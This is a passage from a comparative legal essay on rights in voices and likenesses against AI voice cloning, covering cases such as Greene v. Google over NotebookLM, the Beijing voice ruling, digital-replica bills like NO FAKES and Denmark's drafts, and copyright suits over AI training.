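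State claims over imitated voices are also in tension with section 114(b), under which a sound-alike does not infringe the copyright in a recording. If Congress wanted musicians to be free to imitate records, it is unclear why a state should be able to penalise them. The Ninth Circuit answered in *Midler* and *Waits* that copyright law deals with recordings and songs, and that a voice is neither. That answer is persuasive for advertisements. It would be less persuasive if a singer sued over a cover album that openly imitated her and carried the imitator's name, because her claim would restrict recordings that Congress chose to permit.

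### David Greene and NotebookLM

Google's NotebookLM turns documents that a user uploads into a podcast with two synthetic hosts, a man and a woman. In autumn 2024 a former colleague emailed the broadcaster David Greene to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice* (2026). Greene, who had hosted *Morning Edition* on National Public Radio (NPR) for nearly a decade, had never heard of the product. When he listened, he thought the male host sounded just like him, down to the "uhhs" and "likes" he had spent years trying to lose.

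Greene sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a Californian state court on 23 January 2026. He brought claims under section 3344 and the common-law right of publicity, and for unfair competition and unjust enrichment. *Complaint* (Greene, 2026) alleges that Google trained the voice on his broadcasts, and that it deliberately made the host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used". Google calls the allegations baseless and says it based the voice on a professional actor it paid.

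Google (2026) moved the case to federal court in March, arguing that the claims were about copying Greene's recordings and that copyright law pre-empted them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), by Judge Charles Breyer, returned it to state court on 23 July. He thought the claims concerned the product's output, a voice that people take for Greene's, and treated any copying as only the way Google had allegedly produced it. He reasoned that no recording can contain the whole of a voice, though it can contain the whole of one performance.

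Google also argued that *Midler* did not apply because a human had imitated the voice in that case. Breyer replied that the decision was about imitating voices in general. He described Greene's claims as "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor."

The order is a limited victory for Greene. Breyer decided only which court should hear the case, and federal judges must resolve doubts about that in favour of the state court. He considered only the first half of the pre-emption test because Google failed it. He also warned that the unfair competition claim would be pre-empted if it relied on the copying itself. Vondran (2026), in *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court*, expects Google to raise pre-emption again if Greene tries to recover money for the copying.

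Google then filed a demurrer, the Californian form of a request to dismiss. On 29 October, Coats (2026) reported in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* that a judge had overruled it. The suit can therefore continue, but the court has not decided whether NotebookLM imitates Greene.

*Midler* may also weaken Greene's claim under section 3344. If Google did record an actor, the voice in NotebookLM is the actor's, just as the voice in Ford's commercial was Hedwig's. On the Ninth Circuit's reading, the section would not apply, and Greene would have to rely on the common law. If Google instead trained the host on Greene's broadcasts, he could argue that it had used his own voice. Evidence about training may therefore decide the statutory claim, although Breyer was right that Greene mainly objects to the output.

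### A generic voice or an imitation?

Many male radio presenters speak in a warm, unhurried baritone and sound as if they are talking to a friend. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the newspaper that Greene might lose if a jury heard only "an archetypal anchorperson's tone and delivery" learned from a large amount of data. Greene's complaint quotes a travel news site that compared the hosts' flow to "your typical NPR explainer", a comparison that helps Google more than Greene.

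Greene has better evidence. A reviewer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, wrote unprompted that one host "sounded eerily like" Greene. Mike Pesca, another former colleague, says he recognised him at once. But only people who thought they heard Greene had a reason to contact him. Other users have guessed that the voices belong to the technology podcaster Leo Laporte, or to Dax Shepard and Monica Padman, who co-host a comedy podcast. These guesses make the voice look more like a general type of voice, but they do not defeat Greene's claim, since many listeners may recognise him even if others do not.

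Greene also hired a forensic company, which used software to compare the voices. On a scale from -100% to 100%, the company gave a confidence rating of 53% to 60% that Google had used his voice in training. It considers anything above 50% relatively high. The company found little or no similarity between the synthetic host and other NPR presenters, which makes it less likely that the software had merely detected a speaking style common to public radio.

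The test does not establish that Google trained the model on Greene, although the company's chief executive concluded that it had. An actor who naturally sounds like Greene could produce a similar score, so the next step is to test the actor Google says it hired. The software also measures acoustic similarity, whereas a jury has to consider whether people recognise Greene. A better experiment would play several voices, including the actor's ordinary speech and NotebookLM's host, to people who know Greene's programmes, and ask whom they hear without suggesting names.

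An accidental resemblance should not create liability under *Midler*, which requires deliberate imitation. Otherwise an actor could lose work because a more famous person happens to have a similar voice. Google's instructions to the actor will therefore matter a great deal. Vondran suggests that Greene look for internal messages mentioning him or NPR, recordings of his voice in the training data, and tests in which Google asked people who the voice sounded like.

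If the defendant asked the claimant to perform and was refused, that can also suggest intent, as it did in Midler's case. OpenAI faced this problem in 2024, when many people thought a ChatGPT voice sounded like Scarlett Johansson. OpenAI said it had hired a different actor who used her own natural voice, but its chief executive had asked Johansson to voice the product and she had refused. OpenAI withdrew the voice.

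The law is less clear when a company learns of an accidental resemblance and keeps using the voice. Knowing that listeners are confused is different from intending to confuse them, and a celebrity's letter should not by itself make it unlawful to use a hired actor's natural voice. A company that makes the voice more like the celebrity's after receiving the letter would face a much greater risk of liability.

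### Marlene Dietrich and a dubbing actor in Germany

German courts derive a general personality right from the constitution's protection of dignity and free development of the personality. Separate statutes protect a person's name and picture. In its *Marlene Dietrich* ruling of 1999, the Federal Court of Justice decided that these rights also protect commercial interests. The producer of a musical about the actress had licensed her name and picture for merchandise, including a special-edition car. Her daughter sued for damages, and the court held that heirs can claim them for unauthorised commercial use. It mentioned the voice among the personal features that can have considerable financial value.

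A court in Hamburg, Germany, had already stopped a radio advertisement in 1989 for imitating the voice and typical expressions of Heinz Erhardt, a comedian who had died ten years earlier.

On 20 August 2025 a regional court in Berlin applied the same principles to an AI voice. The claimant was a dubbing actor, whom the German press identified as Manfred Lehmann, the regular German voice of Bruce Willis. A YouTuber had used a synthetic voice that sounded like the actor's in two videos that criticised the government and promoted the YouTuber's own online shop. The YouTuber said he had obtained the voice lawfully from a software provider.

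The court saw no relevant difference between an imitation by AI and one by a human impressionist. It found that a considerable number of viewers would think they were hearing the actor, and some comments under the videos showed that people had recognised him. The man could not rely on satire, because he was making fun of politicians and had used the actor's voice to attract attention. The actor also risked seeming to share the videos' political views. The court ordered the man to pay €4,000, or €2,000 a video, which it thought the actor would have charged for a licence.

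The court treated the unpaid fee as an unjustified benefit, which a claimant in Germany can recover without proving fault. A user who picks a voice from a menu without knowing whom it resembles may therefore still have to pay. But the ruling concerned an imitation. It does not follow that an actor who speaks in his own voice must pay a more famous actor who sounds similar, because he has a personality right in his voice too. This was also a first-instance decision, which other German courts need not follow.

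France reaches a similar result for living performers. In 1975 a Paris court ruled for Claude Piéplu, the actor who narrated the cartoon series *Les Shadoks*, after an advertiser imitated his voice. The court held that he could object to an imitation likely to cause confusion or other harm to him.

France and Germany treat these rights differently after death. In France, a person's right to sue over their image or private life ends when they die, and relatives generally have to show an injury of their own, such as an attack on the dead person's memory. Dietrich's daughter would therefore have had a harder case there over merchandise that did not demean her mother. German law lets heirs bring commercial claims, but the Federal Court of Justice later limited those claims to ten years after death in a case about the actor Klaus Kinski.

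### The Beijing voice ruling

Articles 1018 to 1023 of China's Civil Code protect a person's likeness and voice. Article 1018 defines a likeness as a recognisable external image of a person, in any medium. Article 1019 prohibits making, using or publishing someone's likeness without consent, unless the law provides otherwise. It also prohibits infringing the right by forging a likeness with information technology. Article 1020 permits some reasonable uses without consent, such as those necessary for news reporting or teaching. Article 1021 resolves disputes over unclear licence terms in favour of the person depicted, and article 1022 lets that person end a fixed-term licence early for a good reason. Article 1023 applies these rules to the voice as far as they fit.

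In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court applied article 1023 in a case brought by a voice-over artist named Yin. She had recorded readings for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The media company passed them to a software company, which used them to make a text-to-speech product. An app developer obtained that product through a reseller and offered the voice to its users. Yin discovered that her voice was narrating videos she had never recorded.

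The court held that a person's rights cover a synthetic voice if the general public, or people in the relevant field, can associate it with that person from its timbre, intonation and manner of pronunciation. It found Yin identifiable because the software company had used only her recordings and the output closely matched her voice in all these respects. Voice artists can meet this test more easily than the one in *Midler*, because recognition within the field is enough, and producers may recognise an artist's voice even if the public has never heard her name.

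The court also held that the media company's copyright did not entitle it to let others synthesise Yin's voice. It ordered the media company and the software company to pay her 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. The software company and the app developer had to apologise. The app developer, the reseller and the cloud platform that had sold the product paid no damages, because the court did not consider them at fault for obtaining what looked like a properly licensed product.

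Greene would have a harder case in China than Yin, who could trace the voice to her own recordings. He might persuade a court that radio producers recognise him, but the claim would be doubtful if the voice came from a different actor. The Beijing court did not have to decide how close an independent resemblance must be. Article 1019's reference to forgery suggests that the law is aimed at people who imitate someone, and damages would normally require fault.

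### Pink Lady's three categories in Japan

In 2007 a Japanese women's magazine published an article about losing weight by doing the dance routines of Pink Lady, a pop duo famous in the late 1970s. Without the two singers' consent, it illustrated the article with 14 old black-and-white photographs of them. They sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in 2012.

The Court recognised a right of publicity in the power of a person's name or image to attract customers. It held that a use is unlawful if its sole purpose is to exploit that power, and gave three examples:

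- selling the person's image as something to enjoy in itself, such as a poster
- putting the image on goods to make them stand out, such as a photograph on a mug
- using the image to advertise goods or services

The magazine's photographs fell outside all three. They took up parts of three pages in an issue of about 200 and helped readers follow an article about dance routines.

The Court was considering photographs, but an official commentary on the ruling includes the voice among the features the right can protect. The Court's examples apply fairly easily to voices. If each used a cloned voice, an album of songs would fit the first example, a talking alarm clock the second, and a radio commercial the third. A navigation app that offered a famous actor's voice as a paid extra could fit either of the first two.

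NotebookLM would be harder to classify, and the word "sole" could make a substantial difference, because people use the product mainly to understand their documents. Greene could argue that the voice makes the summaries more appealing and that Google used it for that reason. Google could answer that the voice sells nothing on its own and that exploiting Greene's appeal was not the sole purpose, much as the magazine had used the photographs to explain a diet.

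The right of publicity also does little for someone whose voice has no commercial appeal. Japanese law protects ordinary people from having their pictures taken or published without consent if the intrusion goes beyond what they should have to tolerate in social life. A court could apply that principle to a cloned voice, for example in a fake confession or a humiliating video, but the Supreme Court has not done so.

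### Australia's new privacy tort

Australia has no general right of publicity, so people whose identity helps to sell a product usually rely on passing off or consumer law. Since 10 June 2025 they have also been able to sue under the Privacy Act for serious invasions of privacy. The claimant must show that the defendant intentionally or recklessly invaded their privacy, either by intruding upon their seclusion, for instance by secretly recording them, or by misusing information about them. The invasion must be serious, and the claimant must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances. The court then weighs the claimant's privacy against other public interests, including freedom of expression.

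A claimant need not be famous or prove financial loss. The tort could help a woman whose former partner puts her face and voice into a convincing sexual video, because the law can treat false information as private. It might also help someone if a company used their private voice messages to clone their voice.

The tort offers little help with a complaint like Greene's. Millions of people have heard his voice on the radio, so he would struggle to show that he reasonably expected it to be private. His objection is mainly that Google used it without asking or paying him. If NotebookLM's host discusses a user's tax documents in a voice like his, that reveals nothing about him. An Australian presenter would do better to argue that listeners think she has endorsed the product, and she would probably lose if they don't think so.

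### A voice and a manner of singing

A recognisable voice and a style of singing overlap, because people identify singers partly by how they sing. An older singer with a low, grainy voice might come in slightly behind the beat, slide up to long notes and mutter asides between verses. If a newcomer with a high, clear voice adopted all those habits, many listeners would say she had learned from the older singer, but nobody would think they were the same person. The older singer should have no identity claim in the United States, Germany, France, China, Japan or Australia, whether the newcomer is human or synthetic.

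Suppose a company uses a model to produce a spoken bank advertisement in the older singer's grainy voice, without the sliding notes and asides of her singing style. Her audience would still know her from the first sentence. She would have a good claim in California, Germany and China, and in Japan if her voice attracts customers. In Australia she would need to show that the advertisement misled people about her involvement.

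Cases between these two are difficult. Greene relies on his cadence and mannerisms as well as his tone, and the Beijing court took Yin's pronunciation into account. A speech habit can help identify a speaker even if other people share it. Oetken's distinction in *Lehrman v. Lovo* between copying a whole voice and copying certain attributes of one is helpful, but it doesn't establish how many attributes make up a voice.

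A singer can lose by claiming too much, as Nancy Sinatra did in an older case. In the 1960s the tyre company Goodyear licensed "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'", which she had made a hit, and used other singers to perform it in commercials. Sinatra said they had imitated her voice and style, but the Ninth Circuit rejected her claim in 1970. The court later explained in *Midler* that she had relied on the public's association of her with the song and its arrangement, and that protecting this association would have interfered with the licence Goodyear had bought. Midler, by contrast, objected only to the imitation of her voice, not to the use of the song.

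The same model can therefore produce both lawful and unlawful songs from a prompt asking for a song "in the style of" a singer. One track may have only her phrasing, in a voice listeners do not know, while another may sound so much like her that her fans think she recorded it. As with the plumber in the red cap, blocking her name would not be enough to prevent unlawful results, and a developer who checked the finished audio would have to decide how closely a voice may resemble hers.

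## New laws against digital replicas

Some legislatures have tried to define by statute how closely a synthetic voice or face may resemble a real person's. Courts developed the older rights of publicity and personality largely in disputes over advertisements, whereas the new laws address digital replicas and often cover non-commercial uses. Tennessee and California passed such laws in 2024. The NO FAKES Act is pending in the US Congress, and Denmark's government has its own bill.

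| | Tennessee | California (dead people) | NO FAKES bill | Danish drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Anyone | People whose identity had commercial value when they died | Anyone | Anyone, including foreigners |
| How close | Identifiable voice or likeness, real or simulated | Highly realistic and readily identifiable | Highly realistic and readily identifiable | Realistic imitation |
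| Must the use be commercial or deceptive? | No | No | No | No |
| Term after death | 10 years, longer if the estate keeps using the identity | 70 years | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | 50 years |
| Main remedies | Court orders, losses and profits | At least $10,000 | Fixed sums or actual losses, and removal | Removal from platforms |

### Where the laws and bills stand

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act (ELVIS Act) has been in force since July 2024. California has had two laws since January 2025. One, covered in the table, protects the dead, and the other protects living performers in their contracts. If a contract lets a producer use a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person, that clause does not bind the performer unless it describes the intended uses in reasonably specific terms or a lawyer or union represented the performer. New York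 has a similar rule.

The NO FAKES Act would create a national right. IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) reports that four senators and five House members, from both parties, reintroduced it on 20 May. The House version is H.R. 8915, according to the RIAA, the record companies' trade association. Mollenkamp's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* reports that the committee approved the Senate version by voice vote on 18 June.

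Senator Ted Cruz blocked Senator Marsha Blackburn's attempt to pass the bill on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). One senator can do that when a bill's supporters ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Blackburn had also been negotiating with the White House to include the bill in a larger AI package. If both chambers do not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

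Denmark's government introduced its bill in October 2026, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The law had been planned to take effect earlier. A draft from the Danish Ministry of Culture (2025) named 31 March 2026, and in January EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, expected July, a date some commentary also gives. After the bill was introduced, the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the new year, B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported.

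The Danish drafts would add two rules to the Copyright Act. According to the legal news site Mondaq, one covers imitations of artists' performances and the other covers the characteristics of any natural person. The ministry's draft applies the second rule to "all natural persons, including foreign nationals", so an American whose clone appears on a Danish website could rely on it. The performance rule could help an actor who is unrecognisable under a mask or heavy make-up. It might also come closest to protecting a manner of performing, depending on how judges distinguish a performance from the habits a performer brings to every role.

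In 2025, Italy made it a crime to harm someone by distributing, without consent, AI-altered images, video or voices that are likely to be mistaken for genuine ones. A Dutch draft bill, like Denmark's, would use a related right against deepfakes. The EU's AI Act requires businesses and public bodies that publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, but it does not give the person depicted a right to refuse.

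### Recognition, deception and coincidence

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". It must show a performance the person never gave, or a real one whose fundamental character has been materially altered. Remixes and remasters authorised by the copyright owner do not count. California uses almost the same definition.

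The bill does not specify who must recognise the person. When the Beijing Internet Court ruled for the voice artist Yin, it accepted recognition by people in her field. An American judge would have to decide whether that is enough for an audiobook narrator whom producers recognise at once but most listeners have never heard of.

The NO FAKES Act would not require that anyone be deceived. A fan who publishes a free song in a star's cloned voice could be liable even if the title says "AI cover", because the bill rules out disclaimers as a defence. By contrast, New York's 2021 law on dead performers originally covered a replica in a film only if the public was likely to think it was authorised, and a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits was enough to prevent liability. The state strengthened that law in December 2025.

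A disclaimer keeps people from thinking that someone endorsed a copy of themselves, but it does little for a person whose clone sings a racist song. The sponsors of the NO FAKES Act are mainly concerned with consent, so it makes sense that they reject disclaimers. The drawback is that the bill also covers openly artificial tributes that do little harm, unless an exception applies.

The Judiciary Committee added a limit on liability for accidental resemblance. It protects someone who publishes a replica if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the person it resembles either has no public recognition or has a voice or likeness without commercial value. This protection is narrower than under *Midler*, which makes a company liable only for deliberate imitation, because a famous person with a commercially valuable voice could sue over a coincidence.

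The bill's knowledge requirement reduces that risk. A person or company that publishes a replica is liable only if they know, or deliberately avoid knowing, that it is a replica and that its use is unauthorised. A company that isn't an online service can also escape liability by removing the material as soon as feasible once it knows. But a letter from a celebrity's lawyer could make it hard to keep claiming ignorance, even if the voice belongs to an actor who has always spoken that way. Expressly protecting the actor would be safer.

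### Liability for the tool

A singer may find it more useful to stop the program that makes replicas than to sue a user who publishes one. The ELVIS Act lets people sue over a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission.

The NO FAKES Act would cover a product or service in any of three situations:

- its maker designed it primarily to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals"
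- it has only limited commercially significant use apart from producing them
- its maker, or someone working with the maker, promotes it for producing them

A small model trained only to imitate one actor's face clearly fits the first description. A general voice program does not, and under the bill its maker is not liable merely because the program can produce replicas. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to copyright in *Cox*, where it focused on whether a service was tailored to infringement or its provider encouraged it.

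That protection could help Google against David Greene. People use NotebookLM to understand documents, and Google does not advertise it as a way to hear Greene. Google could therefore argue that the bill protects the company even if NotebookLM's host sounded exactly like him. Greene's present claims under Californian law should survive, because the bill preserves any claim over a digital replica that state law allowed on 2 January 2025.

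Lovo would be a harder case. The company could argue that Genny was a general product because it offered many voices. Lehrman could answer that the "Kyle Snow" voice was a separate service, designed to replicate one man. Lovo might then object that it had never identified him. The bill does not define "specifically identified", but the phrase ought to include a person whom the maker had in mind, since otherwise a maker could avoid liability by using a false name.

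The Danish drafts cover making imitations available to the public, so they would not apply to someone who clones a friend's voice and never shares the result. The NO FAKES Act's rule on replicas would not apply either. California's law on replicas of dead people covers producing a replica as well as distributing it.

### Licences and the dead

A singer could not sell her right under NO FAKES while alive, and creditors could not take it if she went bankrupt. She could license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A child's licence would need a court's approval, could last at most five years and would end when the child turned 18. Collective agreements on digital replicas, such as those negotiated by actors' unions, would be exempt from these rules.

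When a licence expires, a producer may keep using the replicas made under it, as long as the use is consistent with the licence's terms. A singer who licensed an album in her cloned voice could therefore refuse a second album after ten years but might not be able to withdraw the first.

Her heirs would own the right for ten years after her death. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to a total of 70 years, by showing that they or their licensees had publicly used her voice or likeness in the previous two years. The committee made renewal much easier for performers' families by counting the continued commercial availability of a recording or film in which she is readily identifiable as use. A singer's family could probably keep renewing if a few of her old songs were still on Spotify. If she was a teacher who never appeared in a recording or film on sale, her family would normally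 lose the right after ten years.

Such a long term is harder to justify than protection for the living. A dead singer cannot lose work to her clone or have to explain to friends why she seems to support a politician. A clone may still distress her family, but one could distress the teacher's family just as much, so renewal based on commercial use mostly protects the family's income.

### Removal and free speech

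The NO FAKES Act would make an online platform remove a replica as soon as feasible after a valid notice. Platforms for user uploads would also have to use digital fingerprints to find and remove later uploads of the same file. An individual who infringes would owe at least $5,000 for each work. A platform that tries in good faith to comply would owe at least $25,000 for each work if it loses its protection from liability. A platform that makes no such effort could owe $5,000 for every display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 for each work. The person imitated could instead claim actual losses and the infringer's profits if these are higher.

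Critics fear that these sums will lead platforms to remove lawful speech. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told Mollenkamp that the bill gives platforms "a dangerous financial incentive" to remove too much and that its procedure for objecting is unworkable. Trendacosta (2026), writing for the digital rights group EFF in *Tell Congress*, calls the proposal "another layer of internet censorship" that fails to target the real privacy harms.

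Senator Chris Coons, the bill's sponsor, calls it a "real compromise". Its exceptions cover news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, but not sexually explicit replicas. The sponsors also added a procedure for contesting removals. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, presents it as a protection for free speech. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice would owe at least $25,000, and a sender who fails to consider the exceptions in good faith would be treated as acting knowingly. A platform that has registered a contact for notices and reasonably believes that a clip is not a replica would owe only actual damages if it is wrong.

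These replies are stronger on the exceptions than on the procedure. Suppose a platform removes a comedian's video of a cloned senator two days before an election. To object, the comedian must sign a statement in front of a notary, give the complainant contact details and agree to be sued in federal court. The platform may then restore the video but doesn't have to, and it must wait at least 14 days. The election would be over by then, even if the comedian later won in court under the parody exception. Under the DMCA's copyright takedown procedure, an uploader can sign electronically, and a platform that wants full protection from liability must restore the material within 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

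TikTok and YouTube support the bill, which suggests that large platforms believe they can comply. Small platforms may find it harder because they may not have systems for matching uploads. Senator Alex Padilla thought the committee's version was much better than earlier ones, but he still wanted its duties tailored more closely to platforms of different sizes, streaming services and game developers.

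Bos is also right that the bill would not produce a single national rule. It overrides some state claims over replicas in expressive works but preserves those that existed on 2 January 2025, the day after California's two laws took effect. The ELVIS Act and claims like Midler's would survive. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes current state laws as a patchwork, and much of it would remain.

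Congress is also considering a narrower bill, S. 1837, which would let people sue over sexual deepfakes made without their consent. The Senate passed it in January, but the House had not taken it up by November, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The bill avoids most disputes about parody and tribute because few people defend such images as commentary. It would not help a voice actor whose cloned voice is used in advertisements.

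Denmark would use the EU's existing procedure for reporting illegal material. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that receives a sufficiently clear notice of such material has to act on it or risk losing its protection from liability. EPRS explains that the Danish law would provide a legal basis for such notices about imitations. Caricature, satire, parody and pastiche would in principle remain lawful, though moderators would have to recognise them. Stampe still wanted room for satire in October, according to Politiken's *Kulturminister vil forbyde deling af deepfakes* (2026). Denmark had to notify the EU of the draft, and *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, records that the Commission commented on 3 February.

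### China, Japan and Australia

China's Civil Code already gives people rights in their likeness and voice, so its newer rules mostly impose duties on services. Since January 2023, services that let users edit faces or voices have had to prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and obtain that person's separate consent. Since September 2025, services have also had to give synthetic material a label that people can see or hear, and another in the file's metadata. In April 2026 the internet regulator published draft rules on digital humans that would add further requirements for consent and labels.

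In China, labelling a cloned voice as synthetic does not replace the speaker's consent. An app that had clearly labelled Yin's cloned voice would still have used her voice without permission. A label can stop listeners from mistaking a politician's faked speech for a real one, but Yin would still lose work if clients used the clone instead of hiring her.

Japan has no statute specifically on digital replicas, and its government has been working out how existing law applies. The economy ministry has examined when the Unfair Competition Prevention Act covers a person's face or voice, and in 2026 the Justice Ministry convened experts to discuss civil liability for unauthorised AI versions of people's faces and voices. Official guidance could help voice actors negotiate with companies, but it would not bind the courts, which would still apply the Pink Lady ruling.

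Australia began with sexual deepfakes. A 2024 federal law makes it a crime to share sexual material showing an adult without their consent, including material made or altered with AI. In November 2025 an independent senator, David Pocock, introduced a bill that would let people complain to the national online safety regulator about other deepfakes and sue over them. Bills from individual senators rarely pass without the government's support.

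### Why drafters left style out

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, recommended a federal law on digital replicas in July 2024, in the first part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. The law would protect everyone, famous or not. Many artists had also asked for protection against AI imitations of their style. The Office took their worries about competition seriously but did not recommend including style at that time.

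The Office's reasons were partly those that have kept style out of copyright, especially that artists need to be free to build on each other's work. It also thought other laws already gave artists some help, for instance when a seller passes off an imitation as the artist's own work or a developer copies actual pictures.

There is also a practical reason, which is that a style is harder to attribute to one person than a voice. A judge applying the NO FAKES Act has to decide whether a voice is identifiable as one person's, and can play it to people who know that person. If an image merely resembles an illustrator's style, her fans may attribute it to her, while other viewers attribute it to her teacher or a student of both. A law could let all of these artists sue, or only the most famous, but neither would be a sensible way to decide who may use a stylistic feature such as thin red outlines.

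None of the laws and bills described here protects an artist's style as such, even if a user asks for that style by naming the artist.

### A parody, an impressionist and ten singers

Suppose a comedian publishes an AI video in which a senator's cloned voice sings about the senator's travel expenses. The clone is a digital replica under the NO FAKES Act, but the Act's exception for satire and parody should protect the video. The Danish drafts should protect it too. Tennessee exempts satire and parody to the extent that the US Constitution protects them as free speech, and it almost certainly would protect this video.

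The result is less certain if the comedian mocks the senator in the voice of a well-known dubbing actor. A Berlin court rejected a satire defence on similar facts because the actor was not the target. The NO FAKES Act would exempt replicas used "consistent with the public interest" in genuine satire, and would not expressly require the person imitated to be the target. The YouTuber in the Berlin case might have had a better defence under the American bill, although using the voice to promote his own shop would have weakened it.

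The NO FAKES Act does not cover an impressionist who records the senator's song without software, because her voice isn't computer-generated. The Danish drafts would not apply either, because they cover only digitally generated imitations. If she uses a program to make her recording sound more like the senator, the finished voice could be a replica under both the Act and the drafts.

Tennessee's definition is broader. It includes a simulation of a voice and does not require that a computer made it, so it seems to cover an impressionist's serious tribute album as well as a clone. That conflicts with federal copyright law, which allows sound-alikes. A court could avoid the conflict by reading the ELVIS Act's free speech exception broadly, or hold that federal law overrides the Act where they conflict.

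If a producer makes a synthetic voice from recordings of ten singers and listeners recognise none of them, the singers probably have no claim over the voice itself under these replica laws. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose on-screen synthetic performers who are not recognisable as any real performer. That law exempts audio advertisements, however, and gives the ten singers no right to refuse.

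If the producer adjusts the mixture until people readily identify one of the ten in the resulting voice, that person has a claim, regardless of how much the other nine contributed.

The blend could also happen to sound like an eleventh singer whose recordings the producer never used. The NO FAKES Act's limit for coincidence protects the producer if she is unknown, but not if she is a star with a commercially valuable voice. If a star's lawyer sends a letter, the producer might have to choose between withdrawing the track and defending a lawsuit.

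## Training on protected works

The producer who blended ten singers into an unrecognisable voice probably owes them nothing for the voice, but had to copy their recordings to make it. Similarly, suppose a developer trains an image model on 200 pictures from the website of the illustrator who painted the flooded street, and sells only pictures like the football match, which probably infringe no copyright. To train the model, the developer still had to download the 200 files, resize them and load them into memory many times. Making those copies requires the illustrator's permission or a copyright exception, even if no customer receives a copy.

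People seldom need a copyright exception to learn a style, because looking at a picture doesn't copy it. But a student who photocopied all 200 pictures to study at home would need one. The law can therefore treat a person and a model differently even when both have learned the same style and produce the same picture of a football match.

The five legal systems differ more on training than on outputs. Copyright applies country by country, so the relevant law is usually that of the country where the developer makes the copies. During its London trial against Stability AI, Getty dropped its claim over the training of Stable Diffusion because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain.

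### Bartz and Kadrey

American developers rely on fair use. Two federal judges in San Francisco applied it to language models within two days of each other in June 2025. Both ruled that the training in their cases was lawful, but they disagreed about pirated books.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* concerned books used to train Claude. Anthropic first downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. Judge William Alsup considered each use separately. He called training "exceedingly transformative" because Anthropic used the books to build a tool for writing new text and did not offer them to readers. The three authors who sued had not alleged that Claude gave anyone an infringing copy of their work. Alsup also considered scanning the purchased books fair, since each file replaced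 a paper copy that Anthropic owned and the company did not share the files.

Alsup treated the pirated books differently. Anthropic had kept them in a permanent library, including books it had decided not to train on. He held that planning to train on some of them did not excuse taking them all without paying, and he ordered a trial over the pirated copies.

Judge Vince Chhabria was more forgiving in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. He judged the downloads by their ultimate purpose, training, which he agreed was highly transformative. The thirteen authors then needed evidence of harm to the market for their books, and they had very little. Nobody could get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words of any of the books. The authors also argued that they had lost the licence fees Meta should have paid. Chhabria considered this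 circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law requires one. He thought market dilution would often defeat fair use, but these authors had barely argued it. He left open a claim that Meta had shared pieces of the pirated files with others while downloading them.

After Alsup's ruling on piracy, Anthropic settled the authors' class action for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. A US court can award between $750 and $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and the class action covered about 482,000 books, so Anthropic faced at least $360 million in damages if it lost and, in theory, more than $72 billion.

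Alsup had already held the training lawful, so that sum is not the price of training on books, as people sometimes suggest. The settlement covers past conduct, gives Anthropic no licence for future training, and leaves authors free to sue over anything Claude produces. It also offers little to the illustrator, because her pictures are on an open website and the developer did not need a pirate library to get them.

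### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the Third Circuit's decision in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a court's opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to compete with Westlaw by letting lawyers ask questions in plain language.

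Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, explained how Ross trained its program. Ross already had about ten million judicial opinions, which nobody owns, but the program had to learn which passages answer which questions. A contractor, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 memos to teach it. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross then converted the memos into a form the program could process.

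The finished tool answered questions with passages from the opinions and generated no new text, so its users never received a headnote. Ross described these passages in its appeal as "only non-infringing outputs", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. The dispute was therefore entirely about copying during development.

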